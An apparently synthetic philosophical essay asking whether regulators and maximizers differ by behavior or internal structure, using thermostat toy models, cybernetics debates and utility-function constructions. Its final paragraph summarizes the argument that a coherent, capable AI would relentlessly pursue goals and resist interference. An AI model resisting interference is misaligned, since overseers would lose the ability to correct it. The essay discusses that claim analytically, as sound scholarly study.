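# Regulators and maximizers: does the difference lie in behavior or in internal structure?

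## Regulators, maximizers and two ways of telling them apart

A regulator is a system that keeps a variable near a set value by counteracting departures from it. The usual example is a household thermostat, which holds a room near the temperature on its dial. A maximizer is a system that selects actions to make some quantity as large as possible, as a trading program does when it looks for the most profitable sequence of trades. People often contrast the two by pointing out that a thermostat stops heating once the room is warm enough, while some maximizers always seek more. The contrast is hard to state exactly because keeping a room at 20 degrees amounts to keeping the difference between its temperature and 20 degrees as small as possible, so a thermostat can also be described as an optimizer. Philosophers, control engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether the difference lies in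 what such machines do, in how they work inside, or only in how an observer describes them.

Engineers call the value on the dial the setpoint. In *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines, Wiener explained how a house thermostat uses it. If the house is colder than the setting, an apparatus opens the damper or increases the flow of fuel oil; if the house is warmer, the apparatus cuts the flow back. This is negative feedback, in which the measured error between the actual and set values drives a correction that reduces the error. It is called "negative" because it tends to oppose what the system is already doing. Wiener warned that even with negative feedback, a badly designed thermostat may make the temperature oscillate violently.

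*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formally defines a few more terms needed to discuss maximizers. At each step a system receives an observation and returns an action, and its history is the complete sequence of both. A policy is the full rule for choosing the next action based on what the system has observed and done so far, including in cases that never arise. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for preferred ones.

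A policy has to take into account the past as well as the present. For example, McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heat off a degree above the set temperature, turns it on a degree below, and in between leaves it as it is. When the dial is set to 20 and the room is at 20, what the thermostat does depends on earlier temperatures. The heat stays on if the room has been warming up from 19 and stays off if it has been cooling down from 21.

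A test of what kind of system one has can be behavioral or structural. A behavioral criterion uses only inputs and outputs, actual or possible. A structural criterion depends on what the system contains or on what goes on inside it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purpose by observable behavior, and it distinguished the study of an object's outputs and their relation to its inputs from the study of its internal organization. McCarthy drew the same distinction between two kinds of definition, and he included "potential" as well as actual behavior in the behavioral kind.

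### Three machines in one room

A small numerical example makes the dispute more concrete. Let x be the room's deviation from the setpoint in degrees, so that x = 0 is the right temperature and x = 4 is four degrees too warm. At each time step, a machine chooses a number u between -1 and 1, positive for heating and negative for cooling, and x becomes x + u. Nothing else affects the room's temperature.

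The rule machine outputs -x/2, cut off at -1 and 1. It does one line of arithmetic.

The search machine tries candidate values of u, computes the total penalty (x + u)² + u² for each, and outputs the candidate with the lowest total. The term (x + u)² penalizes the deviation that would remain after the step, and u² penalizes effort. This is explicit search, because the machine generates several candidate actions, scores them against an objective and chooses by score.

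The heat maximizer chooses u to make the next x as large as possible. Since x + u grows with u, it always outputs 1.

The rule machine and the search machine are specified differently, but their outputs are identical. The cost, (x + u)² + u², can be rewritten as 2(u + x/2)² + x²/2. For a fixed x, the second term is constant, so the permitted action with the lowest cost is the one nearest to -x/2. When -x/2 lies between -1 and 1, that action is -x/2 itself, which is also the rule machine's output. When -x/2 falls outside that range, the nearest permitted action is -1 or 1, which is where the rule machine cuts its output off.

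At x = 1, the search machine finds that u = -0.5 costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while u = 0 and u = -1 each cost 1. It outputs -0.5, and so does the rule machine. At x = 4, the unrestricted minimum is at u = -2, which neither machine can produce. Among the permitted actions, -1 costs 9 + 1 = 10, -0.5 costs 12.5 and 0 costs 16, so the search machine outputs -1. The rule machine also outputs -1, because it computes -2 and limits the result to -1.

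| Deviation x | Rule machine | Search machine | Heat maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | -1 | -1 | 1 |

The search machine described here is idealized. A physical one can try only finitely many candidates, say in steps of 0.01, so its output could miss -x/2 by up to half a step. The argument does not depend on this idealization, because rounding the rule machine's output to the same grid removes the discrepancy, provided both machines break ties the same way.

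Åström and Kumar (2014) recount in *Control: A perspective* that feedback control has been linked to minimizing quadratic costs since Bellman solved special cases and Kalman gave a complete solution for linear systems in 1960. The cost function was therefore not invented just to make a regulator's behavior match a maximizer's.

### Two questions that people run together

The everyday contrast between thermostats and maximizers bundles two separate questions.

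One is about open-endedness: does the objective have a best value that the system can attain, or is no attainable value enough? The search machine's cost cannot fall below zero, and it is zero when the room is at the setpoint and the heater is idle. In that state the machine has nothing left to improve, and it outputs 0. The heat maximizer's objective has no such resting place. Each single step has a best action, namely 1, but whatever temperature the room has reached, another step makes it hotter. (A real house loses heat through its walls, so the temperature would level off somewhere, and a record of temperatures alone might then suggest a thermostat with a very high setting.)

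The other question is whether the system optimizes anything or merely follows a rule that an optimizer would also follow. On this question, the search machine and the heat maximizer belong together, because each chooses an action by its effect on some quantity. The rule machine does not compare actions or compute costs.

Every combination of answers to the two questions is possible. The combination not yet covered is a heater whose switch has jammed at full power. It outputs 1 at every step, as the heat maximizer does, but it has no objective and makes no choice. The search machine is both a regulator and a maximizer. It keeps x near the setpoint by counteracting departures, and it does so by selecting the action that maximizes a quantity (minus the cost). So "regulator" and "maximizer" are not mutually exclusive, although people often use them as if they were.

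Many loose arguments use evidence about one question to answer the other. One example is the argument that a thermostat cannot be a maximizer because it stops heating at 20 degrees. The stopping shows that any objective the thermostat has is not open-ended, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat optimizes, since the search machine also stops heating. The opposite mistake is to find search inside a system and conclude that the system will push some quantity up without limit. Whether it does depends on the formula it uses to score its candidates.

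Asking whether a machine's objective is open-ended presupposes that it has one, and the rule machine contains no objective. An observer can say that its behavior fits an objective with an attainable best value, but the observer has supplied that objective, and a different observer might supply another.

### What a machine does and what it would do

Each of the three machines starts in a room that is four degrees too cold, at x = -4. All three output 1 for the first three steps, and each room warms to -3, then -2, then -1. Their records are identical up to this point, so an observer who stopped here could not tell a thermostat from a machine that heats without end. At the fourth step, the rule machine and the search machine drop to 0.5, while the heat maximizer continues to output 1.

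The heat maximizer's policy outputs 1 at x = 0 and the other two output 0, even if the room never reaches x = 0 during observation. An experimenter could reveal this difference by setting the room to x = 0. The policies of the rule machine and the search machine agree at every x, so no starting temperature or length of observation will distinguish them by their outputs.

Saying that two systems behave the same can therefore mean either that they have produced the same outputs so far, which is weak evidence of anything else, or that they have the same policy. The second claim is much stronger, and observation alone cannot establish it, because any finite record fits many policies. For example, a machine could follow the rule -x/2 for a thousand steps and output 1 on every step after that. Its first thousand steps would look like those of a thermostat that always follows that rule.

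Someone who believes that only behavior matters can still welcome evidence about a machine's internal structure, because it helps reveal the machine's policy. From the rule machine's single line of arithmetic, a reader can work out its output at x = 1,000, a temperature nobody has tried. McCarthy pointed out that, given the complete listing of a computer program, one can work out its behavior in any environment by simulating the program and the environment together. It is a stronger claim that structure matters even after the whole policy is known, and the rule machine and the search machine are the test case for it.

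A policy also doesn't determine the mechanism that produces it. This point has a precise version in control theory, where Kalman described a linear system through an internal state that stands between its inputs and outputs. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, point out that such a description is never unique, because the relation between input and output stays the same if we rewrite the state in different coordinates or add state variables that never influence the output. Kalman also proved that the smallest possible internal description is unique up to a change of coordinates. This helps only a little in inferring structure from behavior, because an actual machine need not be built according to the smallest description. A shorter mechanism would do the same job without the search machine's candidates and scores, but they still produce the output in that machine.

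### Three candidate answers

Where, then, does the difference between a regulator and a maximizer lie?

On one view, the difference lies in behavior. If two machines would act alike in every circumstance, they have the same effect on the room, and there is no reason to distinguish them by what goes on inside. By this standard, the rule machine and the search machine are of one kind and the heat maximizer is of another. But it is hard to say which behavior counts as maximizing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) includes a proof that for any deterministic policy, there is a goal and a set of assumptions about the environment under which only that policy is optimal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contains a related objection to a recent behavioral definition of goal-directedness. Without further qualification, that definition would make any agent goal-directed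 toward anything outside its influence. A stone that cannot move would count as goal-directed toward reaching a piece of cheese, because it does as well at reaching it as it possibly could.

Others locate the difference in internal structure. By that standard, the search machine belongs with the heat maximizer, provided the heat maximizer compares its options, while the rule machine and the jammed heater do not. McCarthy gave a designer's reason for taking structure seriously. A programmer who wants a certain behavior builds particular qualities into the program, but there are many other ways to get that behavior. Defining the qualities by the behavior would obscure which way the programmer chose. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) assesses a system's policy and contrasts this approach with definitions that require an internal "goal-slot" whose content the system directly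 optimizes. Anyone who takes the structural view still has to say which internal feature makes the difference, and explicit search is only one proposal.

The remaining view is that the difference lies in which description serves an observer better. Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described both as a device that responds mechanically to its inputs and as an agent that pursues goals, so they ask how much sense each description makes to a given observer with particular background knowledge. They place the thermostat close to the boundary, because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are about equally simple. On this view, observers who start from different assumptions can reach different verdicts on the same thermostat, even though its policy is unchanged.

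## Purpose defined by observable behavior

Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted a definition of purpose that would fit a torpedo and a cat equally well. In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues called the study of an object's outputs and inputs "behavioristic" and the study of its internal organization "functional", and they defined purpose by the behavioristic method. Output means any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and input means any outside event that modifies the object. (The word "functional" can mislead today, because many philosophers now call a description functional when it leaves the construction open.)

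"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) leaves out structure so that machines and organisms can be compared. A functional study finds deep differences between them, since organisms consist largely of colloids and proteins and machines mostly of metal, but a behavioristic study finds the same broad classes of behavior in both.

### From activity to prediction

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too broad to be useful without subdivision, so it makes four divisions, each after the first splitting one half of the previous one.

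"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behavior as active or passive by the source of its energy. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls energy that stays outside it.

Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Otherwise it is purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

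Purposeful behavior may or may not involve feedback. With feedback, the remaining error controls what the object does next, as when a target-seeking torpedo turns toward a ship that has changed course. A snake's strike at a frog does not use feedback, because it ends before new information about the frog could alter it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior with feedback.

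Finally, feedback behavior may be predictive. An amoeba moves toward the current position of the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. The order of a prediction depends on how many paths it extrapolates. The cat predicts only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

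Rosenblueth and colleagues used three devices to argue against the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement, though orderly, is not directed toward a specific final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it performs. By contrast, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

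The rule machine and the search machine in the heated-room example belong to the same class as the torpedo. Each has a final condition, the room at its setpoint, and corrects its output according to the remaining error. Both count as non-predictive because neither extrapolates the path of a moving target. The search machine computes the next deviation, x + u, for every candidate u, but only a functional study would show this.

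The heat maximizer fits this scheme badly because it has no final condition. It keeps heating whatever temperature the room has reached. An observer could nominate a final condition, say a thousand degrees above the setpoint, but the machine would pass that temperature without slowing down, much as a clock's hands pass noon. The scheme therefore groups it with the clock as active but purposeless. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also calls this class "random", although the machine's behavior is not random. The scheme includes regulation by error but has no category for open-ended maximization.

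Positive feedback does not describe the heat maximizer's behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues mentioned it only to set it aside, because it adds to an input signal instead of correcting it. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains in a history of control devices that positive feedback drives a device to extremes, but these can lie in either direction. A machine that output x/2 instead of -x/2 would amplify deviations both above and below the target. If the room started one degree too cold, the machine would cool it until it was 1.5 degrees too cold, then 2.25, and so on, whereas the heat maximizer would warm it.

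### Where structure comes back in

Several statements in the 1943 paper seem to rely on what is inside the object. They are not equally damaging to a behavioral definition.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that internal organization limits prediction. A machine that is to track a moving light predictively needs a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret what the cell receives. The paper also considers it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog rules out predictions of the third or fourth order. These claims are about what causes or prevents a kind of behavior, so they are compatible with defining that kind by inputs and outputs.

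"Intrinsically purposeful" can also be read as a description of behavior. If the target moves, the torpedo turns to follow it, while an unattended gun keeps pointing where it was. An observer can see this difference from outside, but must first decide what counts as part of the object, because a gun and its marksman taken together also follow the target.

The requirement of signals from the goal is harder to defend. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then allowed for purposeful behavior without feedback. Nahas (2025), in the dissertation *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. In the first, a signal from the goal starts the act, and this applies to all purposeful behavior. In the second, signals continue to adjust the act, and this applies only to teleological behavior. This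 reading fits their example of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not their example of a machine set to run into a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, because no signal from the light ever reaches the machine. Whoever aimed the machine knew where the light was, and in this respect it is like the gun, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had refused to call purposeful.

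"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" departs most clearly from a behavioral definition of purpose in a passage on voluntary action. It argues that a person who picks up a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex activates output pathways but "does not trip a purpose". The paper calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", not a matter of interpretation, and so makes purpose depend on something inside the body. Perhaps a behavioral test could still separate the two cases, since a voluntary reach would go around an obstacle and an electrically driven one probably would not.

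A light-seeking machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots, gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further and finally misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum show a similar pattern. The hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more widely as it brings a glass to the mouth, and the water spills. From this similarity, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Their method allows this step from behavior to structure because the similarity is used as evidence for a hypothesis about mechanism, not as part of the definition of purpose.

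### Taylor's objections

In 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published a three-part dispute about the definition. Taylor (1950) began it with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and Taylor then published a rejoinder.

Taylor objected to almost every term. If behavior is any change with respect to the surroundings, he noted, then a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He complained that the paper never defined "correlation". The word ordinarily means any mutual relationship or, more precisely, a constant one, like that between the hands of a clock, and he took the paper to mean the looser sense. He also attacked the idea of a final condition, and he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly assuming human purposes.

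In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car following a man down a road with the clear purpose of running him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if the driver were a mechanism with suitable sensors and controls instead of a human being. As Nahas notes, they also changed the classification to include passive purposeful behavior, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

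The static object is not a serious problem because it supplies no output energy, so the 1943 scheme classifies its behavior as passive and the question of purpose does not arise. The car is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine cannot be purposeful simply because it is a machine. If the two cars would swerve, brake and accelerate alike in all circumstances, a behavioral definition has to treat them alike.

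But the car example does not answer Taylor's worry about identifying the goal, because the story includes the goal from the start. A car that follows a man closely might be trying to hit him, to frighten him or to return his wallet. An observer could learn more by having the man stand still and seeing whether the car brakes. That would rule out some goals, but such tests might not always leave exactly one.

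The new category of passive purpose is hard to limit. In 1943 the roulette wheel was the model of a purposeless device, but seven years later a weight on its rim was enough to make it purposeful. The weighted wheel settles with its heavy side down, much as a compass needle settles pointing north. If settling in a particular position is enough for purpose, it is hard to see why a stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill should not count as well.

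Taylor pressed the question of goals in the rejoinder, citing an earlier argument that whatever state a process actually ends in could pass for its goal. He also observed that an agent doesn't have to watch its own behavior to find out what its purpose is. He conceded that he should have stated his own view, and now he did: purposeful behavior springs from a desire for something together with a belief that the behavior will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit, as when a man sits down on a chair that collapses and turns out to have "believed", without ever thinking about it, that it would hold him. This moves the criterion from what a system does to the states behind it, and it leaves open whether a thermostat could have such states. (McCarthy, who thought that it could, had his own objections to defining mental qualities by behavior.)

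As Taylor pointed out, the cybernetic thesis was not new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined a nearly identical proposal in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* used a different provisional definition, that an action is purposeful when it occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects.

### The same end from many starts

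Other philosophers tried to repair the behavioral definition. They reasoned that if any single outcome can pass for a goal, one should look at how reliably a system reaches an outcome when conditions vary. In 1947, Richard Braithwaite introduced the concept of plasticity. A system is plastic toward an end if it would reach that end in many different circumstances, by different routes. Ernest Nagel later paired plasticity with persistence, meaning that changes in the system compensate for disturbances that push it off course. More recently, Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* builds a definition of goal-directedness on Braithwaite's concept.

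These conditions concern a system's whole policy, so a single record of behavior cannot show that a system meets them. The clock fails them because if someone pushes its hands an hour ahead, it stays an hour ahead. The rule machine meets them, since it brings the room toward zero from different starting points and after disturbances. It does so from x = -4, and from x = 1 it goes through 0.5 and 0.25. If an open window then cools the room by two degrees, to -1.75, the next value is -0.875 and the room continues toward zero.

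If the room steadily loses 0.2 degrees per step, the rule machine settles at x = -0.4, where its output of 0.2 replaces the loss, and it never gets back to the setpoint. So "the same end" has to mean an end within some tolerance, which the observer has to choose.

A ball in a bowl is a harder case. Wherever it starts on the sides, it rolls to the bottom, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. Its behavior is plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The ball can even match a regulator exactly. If the bowl has the right curve and holds syrup thick enough to prevent overshooting, the ball covers half of its remaining distance to the center in each time step. A ball that starts one unit away will be at 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The rule machine produces the same numbers when it is within two degrees of the setpoint.

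The original 1943 scheme excluded the ball because gravity supplies its energy, but the compass needle shows that this defence fails. George Sommerhoff, in his work on directed behavior in biology, and Nagel offered a better one. They required the disturbance and the response that compensates for it to be independent, meaning that the general laws of nature allow either to occur without the other. A thermostat meets this requirement because someone can pack ice around the sensor and make the heater run in a warm room, so the usual match between temperature and heating depends on a particular arrangement of parts. The ball does not meet it, because its position in the bowl determines the downhill pull on it, and nobody can change one without the other unless they reshape the bowl.

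The independence condition separates regulators from balls, but not by behavior alone. Suppose two sealed boxes each have a needle that creeps back to zero after an experimenter pushes it. One box contains a ball in syrup, and the other contains a sensor and a motor. If the needles respond identically, the experimenter can tell the boxes apart only by opening them and interfering with the parts separately. The condition is therefore a structural criterion, though a modest one. It requires a separable sensor and effector but leaves open whether the setpoint must also be stored inside. It puts the rule machine and the search machine in the same class.

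### Missing goals and surplus goals

Israel Scheffler's "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) raised two further difficulties. One is that a cat may crouch at a mousehole, plainly waiting for a mouse, when there is no mouse in it. The 1943 definition treats the goal as a correlation with another object, so without a mouse the cat can neither reach the final condition nor receive signals from it.

Plasticity seems to solve this, because the cat's behavior would end with it getting a mouse in many other circumstances. But Scheffler argued that this solution allows too many goals. In some circumstances, the same crouching would end with the cat getting a bowl of cream. The behavior is therefore plastic toward cream as well as mice, although nobody would explain the cat's position at the hole by its wish for cream.

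The heated room also has a surplus goal. In the basic case without heat loss, the rule machine brings the deviation x to zero from every start and after every disturbance, but it brings its own output u to zero just as reliably. Plasticity and persistence therefore don't determine whether the machine is directed at a room at the right temperature or at an idle heater. A sensible objection is that a machine aiming only at idleness would output 0 straight away, but this assumes that the machine takes an efficient route to its goal, and so relies on an idea of optimization that the definition does not contain.

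A related problem is that a failed regulator can have the same policy as a device that was never a regulator. Suppose that an engineer sets the correction far too high, so that the rule machine outputs -2.5x with no upper or lower limit. A deviation of 1 becomes -1.5, then 2.25, then -3.375. Unless the machine starts at the setpoint, it moves further away with each step, so by the plasticity test the setpoint is not its goal. An engineer would call it a badly tuned thermostat. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly described their overshooting light-seeker as a machine that misses its goal. To call the rule machine a failed regulator, an observer has to appeal to its design, to its resemblance to working thermostats or to something inside it.

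### Optimizing systems

The ball counts as an optimizing system under a recent definition of the same kind. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The system includes both the optimizer and what it optimizes, so a team of builders and their half-built house form one system. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back. A satellite nudged out of its orbit has no tendency to return, so it is not an optimizing system.

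One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the final answer is the same. The program is an optimization algorithm in the ordinary sense, and Flint argues that physical systems such as the builders and their house also correct themselves.

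A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition, but a weak one. It recovers from changes to its position or velocity but from little else. If it were turned into a cube, for example, it would stop rolling. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would also get the ball past barriers that gravity alone could not overcome. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, measured by how many kinds of perturbation the system can recover from and how large they can be.

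Two further measures, duality and retargetability, help to place the thermostat. Duality is how separable the part that optimizes is from the part it optimizes, and retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. The thermostat and its room score fairly high on both, since the device is distinct from the air it heats and a small turn of the dial changes the final temperature. The ball scores low because it would need a different valley to end up somewhere else. These measures make much of the distinction that Sommerhoff and Nagel wanted independence to make, but they rate systems by degree and do not exclude the ball.

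Open-ended maximization still does not fit the definition. In the idealized room, the heat maximizer drives the temperature up forever, so the system never settles into a small set of configurations. It does end up in the set of configurations hotter than a thousand degrees, but that set has no upper limit, and whether it is small compared with the basin depends on how one measures sets of temperatures.

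The result reverses if the room leaks heat. Suppose that in each step the room loses a tenth of its deviation from the setpoint, x, and then gains one degree from a heater jammed at full power. The temperature converges to ten degrees above the setpoint (x = 10), where the loss equals the gain. A room that starts at x = -4 warms to that temperature, and a room that starts at x = 20 cools to it, through 19 and 18.1. By Flint's definition, the room and its broken heater form an optimizing system with x = 10 as its target. The heat maximizer produces the same temperatures in this room, and so does a thermostat set ten degrees higher whose controller happens to hold the heater at full power throughout.

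## Why any behavior maximizes some utility function

Braithwaite, Nagel and Flint looked for a system's goal among the conditions the system ends up in. Economists and decision theorists more often look for a quantity that its choices maximize. If that quantity can be anything, every system with a deterministic policy passes this test, even though it sounds stricter because most quantities do not fit most behavior.

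### The construction

A deterministic policy fixes one action for every possible past. For any such policy, we can define a utility function, which we call the policy's matching function, that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy is certain to get 1, whatever it observes along the way. No history has a higher utility, so the policy maximizes its matching function.

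When the rule machine and the heat maximizer both start at x = -4, their histories part at the fourth step. The rule machine's matching function gives its own history 1 and the heat maximizer's 0. The heat maximizer has a matching function of its own, which reverses these scores. The proof requires nothing of a system except a policy, so it also covers a stone, whose only action is to stay put. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about a lectern, which one could credit with wanting to stay where it is.)

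The scoring should be all or nothing, with credit only if every action matches the policy. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) gives a version that awards 1 for each matching action. That works for a system that runs forever, but it can fail if the policy ends the run. Suppose a heater's policy is to output 1 three times and then switch itself off permanently, and to output 0 if it is still running after that. Following the policy earns 4 points. Skipping the switch-off and then following the policy for two more steps earns 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, so the policy no longer maximizes the total. Under all-or-nothing scoring, skipping the switch-off earns 0.

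A policy that uses chance can maximize a utility function, but unlike a deterministic policy, it can never be the only optimal one. Suppose a heater tosses a coin at each step and outputs 1 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Its expected utility is an average over the deterministic policies that it mixes, so it can never beat the best of them. A utility function that assigns 1 to every history made up of 1s and 0.5s makes this heater optimal, but a heater that always outputs 0.5 is then equally good.

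An even shorter proof that every policy maximizes something assigns the same number to every history, so that no policy can do better or worse than any other. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this point in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from an agent's behavior what reward it is maximizing. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, so choosing a reward requires more than fitting the behavior. They favored rewards under which the observed policy clearly beats its alternatives, and among those they preferred small rewards.

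### Three utility functions for the rule machine

The rule machine maximizes at least three utility functions, but they are not equally useful for predicting what it will do next. Suppose an observer has seen the machine only at whole-number deviations and wants to know how it will act at x = 1.6.

| Utility function | Value | Output required at x = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | -(x + u)² - u² for each action | -0.8 |
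| Matching | 1 if every output agrees with the machine's policy, otherwise 0 | Whatever the machine's policy prescribes |
| Constant | 0 for every history | Anything from -1 to 1 |

The quadratic function predicts a specific output at x = 1.6, and the observer would have to give the function up if the machine output -0.3 instead. The constant function is consistent with every output, so no output could refute it. The matching function is consistent with only one output, but the observer has to know the policy at x = 1.6 to work out which.

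An observer could write the formula -x/2 into the matching function, which would then also yield -0.8. But the prediction would come entirely from the formula, so calling agreement with the formula "utility" would add nothing.

More than one utility function may predict the same behavior. The quadratic function scores one action at a time, as the search machine does. A planner that minimized the sum of the same costs over an unlimited future would act differently, because from x = 1, halving the deviation at each step costs about 0.667 in total, while removing 62 percent of it each time costs about 0.618. But suppose the planner minimizes the sum of x² + 2u² over all steps. Near the setpoint, the lowest total cost from a deviation x is 2x², so the planner picks the u that minimizes x² + 2u² + 2(x + u)². That is -x/2, the rule machine's output. The cut-offs at -1 and 1 are also optimal.

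The rule machine's policy therefore fits both a short-sighted objective that weights deviation and effort equally and a far-sighted one that gives effort twice the weight of deviation. The two objectives yield the same output at every deviation, such as -0.8 at x = 1.6. Even an observer who insists on an informative utility function cannot tell from the outputs how far ahead the machine looks, or whether it looks ahead at all.

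### What utility may range over

The matching function needs access to whole histories. If utility may depend on less than that, some behavior no longer maximizes anything of interest.

Consider a trader who will pay a cent to swap item A for item B, another cent to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A. Assume that she judges each swap by the item and the money it leaves her with. Starting with A and 100 cents, she ends up with A and 97 cents. If a utility function U over items and money explains her choices, then

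- U(B, 99) is at least U(A, 100),
- U(C, 98) is at least U(B, 99), and
- U(A, 97) is at least U(C, 98).

Then U(A, 97) is at least U(A, 100), so no utility function over items and money that rises with money can fit her choices. Without the requirement that U rise with money, a constant function would satisfy all three lines.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a cycle like this. A money-pump argument defends a requirement of rationality by showing that someone who violates it could end up paying for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

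Yet the trader does maximize a utility function over histories, one that assigns 1 to the history in which she makes the three swaps and 0 to the rest. This function need not be artificial, since she might simply enjoy trading. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He ends up where he started with less money, as if he had been money-pumped, but he wanted a few days in Paris.

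Ruling out utility functions over histories would also rule out ordinary goals. A pilgrim who wants to walk an entire route is not satisfied if a bus takes her to the last town, although she ends up in the same place. Shah argues that utility functions over momentary states of the world cannot capture everything people care about, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have one. Even if only states are allowed, the observer must still decide which states count as the same. After three swaps, the trader has A again, but she is older and remembers the swaps. If the observer counts this as a different state from the first, the contradiction disappears.

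The heated room shows how much depends on this decision. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a setting in which the current state and action fully determine the next state, and asks about values that depend only on the state at some final time. In the room with one step left, the rule machine goes from x = 0 to 0 when it could have reached 0.5, and from x = 1 to 0.5 when it could have reached 0. A utility function over final temperatures alone would have to rate 0 and 0.5 equally for both choices to maximize it, so it could not explain why the machine ended at one and not the other.

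The search machine has the same policy and fails in the same way, even though it literally maximizes a score, because that score includes effort, which the final temperature does not reflect. "Hotter is better" explains every choice the heat maximizer makes. An observer who allowed only utility functions over final temperatures would therefore identify the heat maximizer as a maximizer but miss the search machine.

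### A test that shoppers can fail

Economists have a precise result about what a restricted kind of utility function can explain. In 1967, Sydney Afriat considered a finite record of a shopper's purchases, with the prices of all goods on each occasion. We can say that a purchase beats another bundle of goods if that bundle would have cost no more at the time, and beats it strictly if that bundle would have cost less.

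Afriat's theorem concerns chains of purchases in which each beats the next. If no such chain leads back to its starting point with a strict win along the way, some utility function gives every purchase on record the highest utility among the bundles the shopper could have bought for what she spent. This function can always be continuous, concave and increasing in the amount of every good. Concavity means, roughly, that further amounts add no more utility than earlier ones did. If a chain does lead back to its start with a strict win, no utility function that increases with every good fits the record.

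Two purchases are enough for a violation. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. A shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5, although two apples and one pear would have cost 4. The prices then switch, and she buys two apples and one pear for 5, although one apple and two pears would have cost 4. She chose each bundle when the other cost less, so each is revealed strictly preferred to the other.

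No increasing utility function fits both choices. On the first occasion, the shopper could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on another apple, which would have given her more utility than (2, 1) alone. She chose (1, 2) instead, so (1, 2) must have a higher utility than (2, 1). By the same reasoning, the second occasion requires (2, 1) to have a higher utility than (1, 2).

If she had instead bought (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), she would have spent 4 each time. The other bundle would have cost 5, so neither purchase shows that she prefers one bundle to the other. One utility function that fits both purchases is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears.

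Afriat's test is based on behavior, and a shopper can fail it. But passing does not show that she calculates utilities. Someone who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears would also pass. Whatever the prices, her habit maximizes the product of the amounts she buys, much as the rule machine's arithmetic minimizes the same quantity that the search machine minimizes.

The test is demanding only because it restricts utility to a function of the quantities of goods and assumes that more is better. If the shopper likes pears only in summer, and made the first purchase in summer and the second in winter, the two purchases are consistent. An observer who lets utility depend on the date of each purchase can always find a function that fits.

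### Does coherence imply goals?

Much recent discussion of these constructions concerns an argument about advanced AI. Its first premise is that an agent will accept losing trades unless its choices are consistent in the way expected utility theory requires. A sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would act like a maximizer of expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of possible outcomes. People then conclude that it would pursue a goal relentlessly and resist interference.

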